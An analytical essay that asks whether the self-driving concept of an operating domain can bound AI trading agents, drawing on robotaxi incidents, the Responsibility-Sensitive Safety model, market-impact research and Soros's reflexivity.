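# Whether markets can be bounded like roads: reflexivity, opponents and the operating domain of economic AI agents

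## What an operating domain is and why markets are said not to have one

An operational design domain, or operating domain, is the set of conditions for which engineers built an automated system and in which its maker claims it works safely. The term comes from self-driving vehicles. A robotaxi company claims only that its cars can drive in a certain city, on certain roads and in certain weather, and regulators grant permits on that basis. Developers now build AI agents that trade securities, negotiate purchases and set prices, and it is natural to ask them for the same kind of claim. Some argue that nobody can make one, because a market, unlike a road, responds to what the agent does and contains people who profit from finding the agent's limits.

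### What a domain contains

The usual definition of an operating domain comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the "levels" of driving automation. The domain is the set of operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of weather, geography and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. A Level 4 vehicle drives without human help inside such a domain. Level 5 is the only level without this restriction, because the system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could.

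The example below shows how a robotaxi's domain might be defined. The area, speed, weather and time of day are those listed for the company Zoox in an older permit list from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. The road type and traffic entries are invented to complete the example.

| Part of the domain | Entry |
|---|---|
| Area | Foster City, and part of San Francisco's South of Market district |
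| Road type | City streets, no freeways |
| Speed | Up to 40 mph in Foster City, 45 mph in San Francisco |
| Weather | Clear conditions, light rain, fog |
| Time of day | Day and night |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians; no active construction zones |

All the entries have to hold at once. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, put this into mathematical form. List n measurable conditions, so that any situation is a point x in an n-dimensional space. Each rule R is a yes-or-no test on x, and the domain is the set of points that pass every test:

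D = { x : R₁(x) = 1, R₂(x) = 1, …, Rᵣ(x) = 1 }

A rule may link several conditions, as when the permitted landing speed of an aircraft depends on wind and visibility.

Nobody expects such a list to be permanent or exhaustive. Waymo (2018) announced a testing permit for roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph, in weather no worse than fog and light rain. The domain statement of Waymo (2026) covers all speed limits and all roadway types open to ride-hailing. The company applied to regulators for each extension. Here, a domain is "fixed" if its maker writes it before deployment and does not rewrite it in response to each event. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a draft standard for machine-readable domains, states that no definition will cover everything that occurs on a real road, and calls for a clear boundary instead. It also excludes behaviour from the domain, which lists the types of road user a vehicle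 may meet but leaves their actions to the test scenarios.

### What engineers use it for

Developers use the operating domain in a safety argument, the structured case that a system is safe enough to deploy. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins asks the developer of a vehicle to show that it drives safely while the stated conditions hold, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

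One use of an operating domain is to limit testing. A shuttle that runs only in daytime doesn't have to be tested in the dark. Rules proposed by the California DMV in April 2025 would require a maker to drive at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain before applying to deploy (heavy trucks fall under a separate rule). For systems that learn from data, though, the test cases have to match the domain in how often things occur as well as in what occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy would be 94% on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if those numbers were swapped. If the test matched the proportion in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, the figure would be 90.7%.

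The boundary also determines when the system should stop. A Level 4 vehicle that leaves its domain performs a fallback to reach what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. For example, it might pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and call roadside assistance. A brief lapse need not trigger the fallback, so a car whose domain requires visible lane lines may continue through a short faded stretch, steering by its map and the vehicle ahead. For a trading agent, the closest equivalent to pulling over is cancelling all open orders.

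Outsiders learn from the domain what the maker is claiming. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, wrote its best-practice guide so that manufacturers could use shared terms to describe their domains to public agencies and the general public. The California DMV's proposal goes further and would require each manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the domain it has disclosed.

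### From vehicles to AI in general

These uses are not specific to driving. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed operating domains for AI systems of all kinds, including general models that handle text and images. Khlaaf argued that a general model has too many possible applications for its risks to be assessed across all of them. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying flying machines in general. The proposed taxonomy describes a domain by its application, the people involved, the channels through which data and outputs pass, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake.

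Khlaaf's taxonomy lists "Finance & Economics" as one of seventeen sample applications. It has no entry for prices, liquidity (how much one can trade without moving the price) or other traders' conduct, though Khlaaf invites users to add their own categories.

The idea has since spread. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency already defines the term for any AI-based system, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on railway applications, recommends it for every use of AI. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a domain one of four parts of a proposed assurance document for agents at banks and other financial firms. The objection that markets have no such domain is therefore relevant to a current proposal.

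### The argument

No single author appears to have stated the objection from end to end. Its pieces lie scattered across writing on certification, trading agents and safety engineering. Put together, they run like this:

1. An operating domain describes an automated system's surroundings.
2. The surroundings of a road vehicle do not depend on what the vehicle does, and they do not seek out the conditions in which it fails.
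3. A market responds to the agent that trades in it.
4. A market contains adaptive opponents, who observe the agent and change their behaviour to profit from its weaknesses.
5. So nobody can give a fixed operating domain for an agent in a market.

An operating domain mostly describes a vehicle's surroundings, but it can also limit the vehicle's own actions. One of the examples in SAE International's definition is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The base and the daylight are environment conditions, while the speed cap is an action limit. ASAM also counts the vehicle's designated speed as part of the domain. Road environments also respond to the vehicle to some degree, since other drivers react to a robotaxi and a few people obstruct one on purpose.

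The two claims about markets have better support. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2020 paper that takes automated trading as one of its cases, warns that some approaches to assuring such systems need "a very good model of the environment, and its reactions". *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) defines an agent in an economic setting as a system whose actions affect the economic environment around it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, lists runaway feedback loops in volatile markets as a risk specific to trading agents.

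*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) compares trading with fields such as healthcare, law and software engineering on six properties that make a compromised agent damaging. It rates only trading high on all six, which include inputs written by adversaries and close coupling to other actors. An adversary who writes what the agent reads differs from a counterparty who trades against it, but both look for the agent's weak points and gain by finding them.

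Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a further step from "the surroundings respond and contain opponents" to "nobody can fix a domain". At least three different steps could make that connection, and each turns the conclusion into a different claim.

### Incoherent, unverifiable or misplaced

A fixed domain for a market agent can be defined, even though the agent's own actions affect whether it stays inside. The point x was supposed to describe the surroundings alone, but in a market the price a moment from now depends partly on the order the agent places now. Even so, "The exchange is open and the price stands within 2% of yesterday's close" is a yes-or-no test, whoever moved the price. The strongest reading of the conclusion, that a fixed domain is incoherent because no such set can be defined, is therefore wrong. Its defenders must mean that conditions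 before the agent acts give no assurance about the conditions it will face afterwards, so the set, though well defined, cannot support a claim of safety. Whether that is true depends on whether anyone can put bounds on the market's response.

A more modest reading accepts that the set exists but denies that anyone can test an agent across it. Historical prices record a market in which the agent was not trading. Once it starts trading, the frequencies that Wiesbrock wants test cases to match may shift, and opponents can shift them on purpose. In the cat-and-dog example, someone who chooses the pictures and gains from every error will send only dogs, so the relevant accuracy becomes 85%, whatever the proportion of dogs in Germany. Christensen and colleagues' method, which constructs a domain from data already collected, faces the same difficulty if anyone applies it to a market that changes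 when the agent arrives. On this reading, a published domain may be accurate, but the evidence for it is weaker than the same evidence would be for a car.

The last possibility is that the domain is misplaced because its author described the market when it would have been more useful to describe the agent's limits: the largest order it may place, the most it may hold and the total it may lose before it stops. Practice already leans this way. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, lists position limits, concentration caps and switches that halt trading as requirements for deployment, and finds that published work seldom specifies them in enough detail to reproduce. Yet the survey also says trading should halt when market conditions leave an "approved operating envelope", which is a condition on the environment. A reader who thinks the domain is misplaced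 can still accept operating domains, since they already include limits on the agent such as the 25 mph cap, and disagree only about which entries matter most.

A regulator should respond differently to each of these readings. If a domain is incoherent, asking for one is pointless. If it is coherent but unverifiable, the regulator can ask for it but should discount the test results. If it is misplaced, the regulator should redraft the form.

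### Reflexivity and adversity

The argument also conflates two properties of markets that can occur separately. Reflexivity means that participants' beliefs and actions change the course of the system. Adversity means that others gain from the agent's mistakes. Two invented cases show each property without the other.

Reflexivity can take an agent outside its operating domain even when it has no opponent. Suppose a share is priced at $20.00, unchanged from yesterday's close. Other traders have posted offers to buy 1,000 shares at $20.00, another 1,000 at $19.99, and so on down, one cent at a time. They do not watch the agent and will not revise their offers. The agent sells 50,000 shares at once. Its order uses up fifty price levels, from $20.00 down to $19.51, and this fall in price is its market impact. The agent sells at an average of $19.755, so it receives $12,250 less than it would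 have if every share had sold at $20.00. Suppose also that the agent's domain requires a price no more than 2% below yesterday's close, which means at least $19.60. The price met that condition when the agent placed the order, but the order itself pushed the price below the limit, and the last 9,000 shares sold outside the domain.

To see adversity alone, suppose an agent offers to sell one share to a dealer. The share is equally likely to be worth $18 or $22. The dealer knows which, but the agent does not and asks the average, $20. The dealer declines if the share is worth $18 and buys if it is worth $22, so every completed sale costs the agent $2, although its price was right on average. Economists call this adverse selection. The order is far too small to move the market, so price, volume and volatility all look normal, and a monitor that checks only those conditions would detect nothing.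 Asking $21 would only halve the loss on each sale. This dealer uses only its better information, whereas an adaptive opponent would also study how the agent sets its prices.

A limit on order size affects the two agents differently. The first could have sold 1,000 shares at $20.00 and moved the best offer by one cent. The second was already trading the smallest possible amount. A cap limits how much it can lose in one trade but does not make its next trade any better.

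Khlaaf similarly distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. This distinction only loosely matches the one between reflexivity and adversity, because an agent's impact on the market also costs the agent money, but it helps to separate the readings of the claim that markets have no operating domain. The charge of incoherence rests mainly on reflexivity, which makes the agent's surroundings depend on the agent. Adversity is more of a problem for verification, because once testing is over, an opponent can repeatedly trigger a weakness that would otherwise rarely appear.

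## How far roads are indifferent to the vehicle

Roads are only partly indifferent to the vehicle. Weather and road surfaces don't respond to what a car does, but other road users brake, yield and cut in partly because of it. Engineers still write operating domains for cars, and how they handle other road users is relevant to what could be done for markets.

### Rain and other drivers

In 2026 Waymo issued a software recall and temporarily suspended some service after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. The car's approach did not change the depth of the water, so engineers can record such a scene and replay it to the next version of the software, and the recording will still be accurate. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars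 that keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands. Many of those situations may be merely unfamiliar, which is a different problem from surroundings that respond to the car.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye argue that developers can test a car's sensing on recorded data, with minor corrections for how the car's own movement changes its view. But developers cannot test its planning this way, because other drivers respond to the car's decisions.

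A simulator does not solve the problem. Suppose it predicts a driving program's accident rate almost perfectly, and the developer then changes the program so that, about once in a hundred million times, it makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old program never made that move, so the simulator may not model how people react to it, and its past accuracy is no evidence that it does. Testing on real roads is hardly easier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours and ask for a machine a thousand times safer. Showing this statistically would take roughly 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require driving them all again.

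This closely resembles the objection that historical prices come from a market in which the agent was not trading. If that objection ruled out operating domains altogether, it would also rule them out for cars.

### Assuming what others may reasonably do

Nobody can promise that a car will never be in a collision, because a car surrounded by others on a busy highway can be hit whatever it does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that forbidding this situation "amounts to staying in the parking lot". With their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), they promise only that the car will not cause a collision, provided that other road users stay within stated limits. They base the model on the legal duty of care, under which a driver must allow for reasonable mistakes by others but not for everything they could physically do.

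The simplest case is one car following another. The developer assumes that the car in front will brake no harder than a_max,brake. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond, and in that time it may still be accelerating at up to a_max,accel. It then brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake. If the follower's speed is v_r and the front car's speed is v_f, the smallest safe gap is:

d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) }

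The terms before the minus sign add up to the distance the follower needs to stop, including the distance it travels during its response time. The term after the minus sign is the distance the front car covers while stopping, which the follower can also use.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² in the meantime and then brakes at 5 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 10 m/s², which is the limit a German regulation lets developers assume, according to an overview by the engineering standards body IEEE (2022). The other values are illustrative. The gap must be at least 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 20 = 34.35 metres. Other assumptions give other gaps:

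| Assumption | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|
| Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 29.35 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 34.35 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 54.35 m |
| Wet road halves the braking of both cars (10 to 5 m/s², 5 to 2.5 m/s²) | 58.45 m |

Weather changes the numbers in this calculation, but somebody has to choose the limit it assumes for the other driver's behaviour.

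The safety proof works by induction. While the gap is at least d_min, the follower may drive freely. Once the gap falls below d_min, the follower must start braking at the required rate within ρ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was still sufficient when the danger began, so this response always prevents a collision, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the model in a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that no collisions occur along the direction of travel.

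The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than the developer assumed. Suppose the developer assumed a maximum of 8 m/s², the follower kept a gap of exactly 29.35 metres and the front car braked at 10 m/s². If the follower responded as slowly and braked as gently as the model permits, it would hit the stopped car at about 7 metres per second, or 16 mph. Assuming a higher maximum would prevent this but require longer gaps, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming an instant stop would not allow normal traffic to flow. They want regulators to set the values.

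Other methods make similar exclusions. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) cites work by Althoff and colleagues, who calculate the areas that other road users could soon reach. Their calculation leaves out behaviour that would make the other road user solely responsible for an accident.

IEEE turned the practice into a standard, IEEE 2846, published in 2022. It specifies which assumptions about other road users a developer must consider in a set of common situations. When one vehicle follows another, the developer needs a limit on how hard the vehicle in front may brake. When a pedestrian is crossing, the developer needs limits on walking speed, on how quickly the pedestrian may change direction and on response time. The overview gives these limits as symbols. A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes ways to choose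 the values and update them as a situation develops, though IEEE warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

The limits must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A literature review summarised by IEEE lists one average speed for jaywalkers of 1.8 metres per second and one maximum of 12.4, about the top speed of a world-class sprinter. A car that allowed for someone running out at that speed from behind every parked van would barely move, so developers have to consider how often such behaviour occurs as well as whether it is possible.

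That works as long as the rate stays roughly constant. Someone who knows what the developer assumed and gains by exceeding it can make a rare action common.

### People who exploit or attack the car

Pedestrians may do this without any hostile intent. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models an encounter between a pedestrian and a car as a game of "chicken", in which whoever refuses to give way wins, unless both refuse. Pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. An automated car is neither, so a pedestrian can step out and expect it to stop, provided it has room to brake.

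Pedestrians have less reason to wait for cars that are more likely to stop, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the time saved by crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian, and being hit is a loss of 100,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 encounters, stepping out carries an expected loss of 10, so the pedestrian waits. If automated cars fail to stop once in a million, the expected loss is 0.1, so the pedestrian goes. A developer who measured pedestrian behaviour before the cars had earned that safety record would therefore underestimate how often people step out afterwards.

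Pedestrians also have to know which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes. With the same numbers, a pedestrian who could not tell which cars were automated would step out only if more than about 91% of them were. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors.

The evidence for this behaviour is mostly theoretical. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* reports that Millard-Ball had not tried stepping in front of an automated car himself. The predicted harm is also mainly delay, so the car may remain safe but become much less useful. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) predicts slow city traffic, and perhaps fences along pavements to keep pedestrians off the road.

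Some people deliberately attack self-driving cars. In 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a later act of vandalism that endangered a passenger. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier label it as a speed limit sign. They tested only the classifier, whereas a complete self-driving car may also have a map that shows the stop sign.

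These attacks have different implications for an operating domain. The cone and the stickers exploit weaknesses in the software, as an adaptive opponent in a market would. Fire destroys any car, but a robotaxi that will not drive at people standing in front of it may be unable to take its passenger away. Stopping is the standard safe state for a self-driving car, but it is also what someone trying to trap the car wants it to do.

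### When the fleet changes the traffic

Robotaxis can also change traffic without anyone exploiting them. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and Fortune (2025) describes other drivers swerving around them.

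The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays contributed to congestion. If fifteen requests arrived each minute and staff could answer only ten, for example, a hundred cars would be waiting in the road after twenty minutes.

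Asking for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car, but it can create an obstruction when hundreds of cars do it. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which makes it hard to clear a jam by treating each car independently. Each car's surroundings in effect included many copies of itself, so an operating domain that listed only weather, streets and speeds would not have shown the problem.

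It is unclear how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo as mainly blaming the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert quoted by Smart Cities Dive, called the robotaxis' failure "entirely foreseeable". Both could be right, since a foreseeable failure may have made an already severe jam somewhat worse.

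A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted on the city's roads, and police blamed a "system failure", according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The local fleet had more than 1,000 cars, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk response of stopping where they were. It also reports several rear-end collisions, though police had said there were no injuries. Police were still investigating the cause at the time, so the commentary's explanation needs some caution. The commentary also describes a draft national standard that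 would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own. Robotaxi permits were in force again by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

In San Francisco on 4 July 2026, one disabled Waymo held up a line of others, which waited behind it instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) quotes a resident who saw human drivers slowly realise that the cars were not moving and overtake them one by one. Some Waymos ran out of power in the jam and became obstacles themselves. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens of stranded cars, while SlashGear reports about a dozen. Waymo told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*) that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion.

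### Incentives on roads and in markets

Roads, then, respond to vehicles, and some people on them exploit those vehicles. Markets still differ, largely because the incentives to exploit an agent are stronger. A pedestrian who makes a robotaxi stop gains a few seconds. Someone who disables one with a cone may gain attention for a cause but has to walk up to each car, and a vandal risks injury and prosecution. A trader who finds a weakness in an automated agent earns money from it, can often repeat the trade from a desk and usually breaks no law. Far more people will therefore look for weaknesses in trading agents than in robotaxis, and they will look for longer.

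So far, the difference between roads and markets is one of degree. Criminals already stage collisions with human drivers to collect insurance money, and they could try the same with robotaxis. Pedestrians can exploit a robotaxi without any criminal motive, and more of them could do so as the fleet grows. In markets, meanwhile, many counterparties just want to buy or sell something and have no interest in the agent's flaws.

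The difference in payoffs comes closer to a difference in kind. In the game of chicken, a collision is the worst outcome for both sides, and the pedestrian steps out only because they expect to avoid one. Almost everyone on the road therefore wants to avoid the collisions that the car's safety case covers. A trader need not want an agent to avoid losses. In the earlier example, the dealer who knows what a share is worth gains exactly the $2 that the agent loses on each sale. Arsonists and criminals who stage crashes don't share the interest in safety either, but a car developer can treat them as exceptions, while a developer of trading agents has to expect such opponents as a normal part of business.

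Some of a developer's assumptions about other road users depend on habit, such as how often pedestrians run into traffic, and these become less reliable once people gain from breaking the habit. Others depend on physics, so a criminal who brakes sharply in front of a robotaxi still cannot brake harder than the tyres and the road allow. If the developer's assumption covers that maximum and the robotaxi has had room to keep its distance, sharp braking will not cause a crash, whatever the driver's motive. Cutting in closely before braking could still cause one, though under RSS the robotaxi would not be to blame. A trading agent can lose money even when it is not to blame, so its operating domain needs limits on the market's response that hold even when someone profits from testing them.

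## How a market responds to an agent's own trades

When an agent buys shares, its order uses up some of the shares on offer, so the price rises. Other traders may take the order as a sign that the share is worth more and raise their own prices. Agents running similar software may also place the same order at the same moment and push the price up further. Researchers can estimate the average effect of using up offers quite well but know much less about the other two responses.

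### Using up the offers

Many exchanges match buyers and sellers in a limit order book, which Lillo (2021), in *Order flow and price formation*, describes as a system of queues. A trader can post a limit order, which sets the worst price they will accept and stays in the book until someone takes it or the trader cancels it. A trader can also send a market order, which trades immediately at the best price available.

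The agent that sold 50,000 shares in the earlier example used one large market order. The other traders left their offers unchanged, so an order twice as large would have moved the price twice as far. Large traders avoid such orders. According to *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025), only about 0.01% of a day's trading volume is typically waiting at the best price for the most liquid shares in Tokyo. An order for 1% of the day's volume is about a hundred times that amount, so traders split it into small pieces and send them over minutes or hours, while other people post new offers.

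The average impact of such a split order follows the square-root law:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the total size of the order, V is the volume the whole market trades in a day, σ is the daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price change) and Y is a constant of about 1. With Y = 1 and a volatility of 2%, the law gives these values:

| Order size, as a share of daily volume | Average change in price |
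|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 0.63% |
| 25% | 1.00% |

Under the square-root impact law, an order a hundred times larger moves the price only ten times as far, regardless of how long the order takes. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two orders of equal size, one making up 0.1% of the market's trading while it runs and the other 1%. The law predicts the same impact for both, and the paper reports that the data agree. An agent therefore cannot avoid its impact by trading more slowly, and a cap on each order does little to limit the effect of a long series of orders.

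The most thorough test is Sato and Kanazawa's *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024). They used records identifying the trading account behind every order for all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. When a trader sent consecutive market orders in the same direction on the same day, they treated them as one large order. They estimated the exponent in the formula, which is 0.5 for a square root, separately for each stock. They counted a stock before and after the exchange's 2015 trading system update as two cases, which gave 2,299 cases in all.

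The average exponent was 0.489. To check whether the gap from 0.5 was real, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices that followed the square-root law exactly and applied the same method to them. The simulation also gave 0.489, so the gap probably comes from the method. Across 1,293 active traders, the average was 0.493, which suggests that the shape of the curve does not depend on who is trading.

The constant Y is less certain. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares. The data had no account names, so Vasaikar had to infer which trades belonged together. A square root fitted much better than a straight line, but the estimate of Y was 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With 0.34, an order for 1% of daily volume would move the price by 0.07% instead of 0.20%. Sato and Kanazawa's average was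 0.84, though they measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices.

A more serious limitation for an operating domain is that the square-root law describes an average. In *Co-impact* (2018), Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues studied about 7.7 million large orders that institutional investors placed in US shares between 2007 and 2010. Their best-fitting formula explained only about 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes, partly because their data covered about 5% of all trading. The law is closer to a figure for how hard drivers brake on average than to the maximum braking that the car developers in the previous section assume for the vehicle in front. Sato and Kanazawa also left out days when the exchange's price limits or circuit breakers (automatic trading halts) took effect, which are the days when a safety argument most needs a bound.

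Bucci and colleagues found that the law held fairly well only for orders between 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, so the 25% entry in the table is an extrapolation. Above 10%, measured impact levelled off or even fell. They suspect this happened because traders buy more when the price is falling and less when it is rising, so the result doesn't show that very large orders are cheap.

### What other traders infer

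Lillo gives three possible reasons why a price rises after someone buys. The purchase may reveal private information, which leads others to revise their valuations. The buyer may have correctly predicted a rise that would have happened anyway. Or the purchase may have reduced supply, which would raise the price regardless of what anyone knew.

Maitrier and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They shuffled the identities of traders in the Tokyo data and assembled artificial large orders from trades by different people. These orders followed the same square-root law as real ones, and they concluded that impact is essentially mechanical. Their result is good evidence that the market does not respond to the plan behind a series of trades, but weaker evidence against the idea that traders infer information from each trade, because orders on the exchange are anonymous. Sellers who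 suspected that any buyer might know something would raise their prices after every purchase, whether or not the buyer was informed. Maitrier and colleagues did find that sellers tend to raise their prices after someone buys.

One model in Lillo's review shows how expectations could affect the response. Leaving out random noise, it is:

change in price = G × (ε − ε̂)

Here ε is +1 if the next order is a purchase and −1 if it is a sale, ε̂ is the value traders expected from earlier orders, and G sets the size of the response. Suppose traders think there is an 80% chance of a purchase, so that ε̂ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A purchase then raises the price by 0.4G, while a sale lowers it by 1.6G. If an agent buys in a regular pattern, others come to expect its purchases, and each one moves the price less. If the agent suddenly sells, the price falls further than usual. The response to an order therefore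 depends partly on earlier orders.

Researchers still disagree about whether the square-root law depends on such learning. Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives the law from the assumption that price changes are unpredictable both with and without any particular trader, because other traders adapt to that trader's habits. Bouchaud and colleagues reply that other traders would have to work out which anonymous trades came from the same source, which they consider implausible. They add that, on one reading of Bonart's argument, the law should not hold for a large order placed long after a trader's last one, but the data they know of suggest that it does. If Bouchaud and colleagues are right, the developer of a newly deployed agent can use the law from the first day, even though nobody has had a chance to learn the agent's habits.

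### Similar agents trading together

According to Bucci and colleagues, the market responds to the net total of everyone's orders, however that total is divided among investors. If a hundred agents each buy 0.1% of the day's volume, the price should move as if one trader had bought 10%. With the same volatility as before, the price would rise by 0.63%, while each agent alone would have raised it by only 0.06%.

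How often this happens depends on how similar the agents' decisions are. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, measures the similarity by ρ, the average correlation between the trades of each pair of agents. If N agents each trade an amount s and are equally likely to buy or sell, the typical size (the standard deviation) of their net order is:

s × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to a hundred agents that each trade 0.1% of daily volume, then uses the square-root law to find the price change.

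| Correlation ρ | Typical net order, share of daily volume | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.36% |
| 0.3 | 5.5% | 0.47% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.63% |

Even a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 produces about three quarters of the price change that identical agents would cause. Gong expects ρ to rise when agents react to the same signals or depend on the same suppliers, and to fall when their models and data differ. Gong also proposes that herding and sudden withdrawals of liquidity are more likely when agents rely closely on common signals. These are hypotheses, since Gong has not calibrated the model to market data.

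The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, raises the same concern in its exploratory study *AI in Capital Markets* (2026). Its example is a false post on X in April 2025, from an account with little more than 1,100 followers, which claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 index of US shares swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then fell back before the White House denied the rumour. The AFM attributes the swing partly to trading models that read the same news. But people who believed the post would also have bought shares, and the example does not show how much of the movement came from models.

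AFM also reports that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not yet widespread. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the effects of similar orders add up in a market than that AI agents already produce such orders. AFM recommends testing models for synchronised behaviour before they cause trouble, and asks supervisors to examine how models interact as well as how each one behaves.

### Soros's reflexivity and the Lucas critique

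The investor George Soros popularised the word reflexivity in finance. *Fallibility, reflexivity and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from the propositions that people's views of a situation are always partly wrong and that these views change the situation when people act on them. Soros contrasts this with a statement such as "It is raining", which is true or false whatever anyone believes. Rain is also a typical entry in a car's operating domain. The statement "This share will rise", however, can become true because enough people believe it and buy.

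The impact formula describes how trades change a price, but it has no term for what the company is worth. Soros argues that prices can also change the company's value. Suppose a company has 100 shares and earns $100 a year, or $1 per share, and that a fair price is $10. The company needs $1,000 for a project that will earn another $100 a year. At $10 it must issue 100 new shares, and earnings per share stay at $1. If enthusiastic buyers have pushed the price to $20, it issues only 50, and earnings per share rise to $1.33. The buyers overvalued the company, but their mistake made each share more valuable. The company would now look better to an agent that had learned to compare prices with earnings.

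Soros distinguishes self-correcting feedback, which brings beliefs and reality back together, from self-reinforcing feedback, such as a bubble, which drives them further apart. The impact of an ordinary large order is self-correcting, since Bouchaud and colleagues report that it fades after the order ends. But Soros's theory gives someone writing an operating domain no way to measure in advance which kind of feedback is coming or how far it will go.

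Soros admits that reflexive feedback loops "have not been rigorously analyzed" and partly accepts the complaint that the theory states the obvious, but says economists ignored the obvious for too long. Academics later took up the idea in a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology*, with contributions from 18 scholars according to INET Oxford. *Soros's Reflexivity Concept in a Complex World* (2013) credits Soros with an important analytical contribution for linking thought and action through two feedback loops. *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory* (2013) argues that mathematical models can include the kind of error Soros describes, where nobody knows the probabilities. Such models would make the theory more exact, but a model that allows for unforeseeable change cannot guarantee a fixed limit on the market's response.

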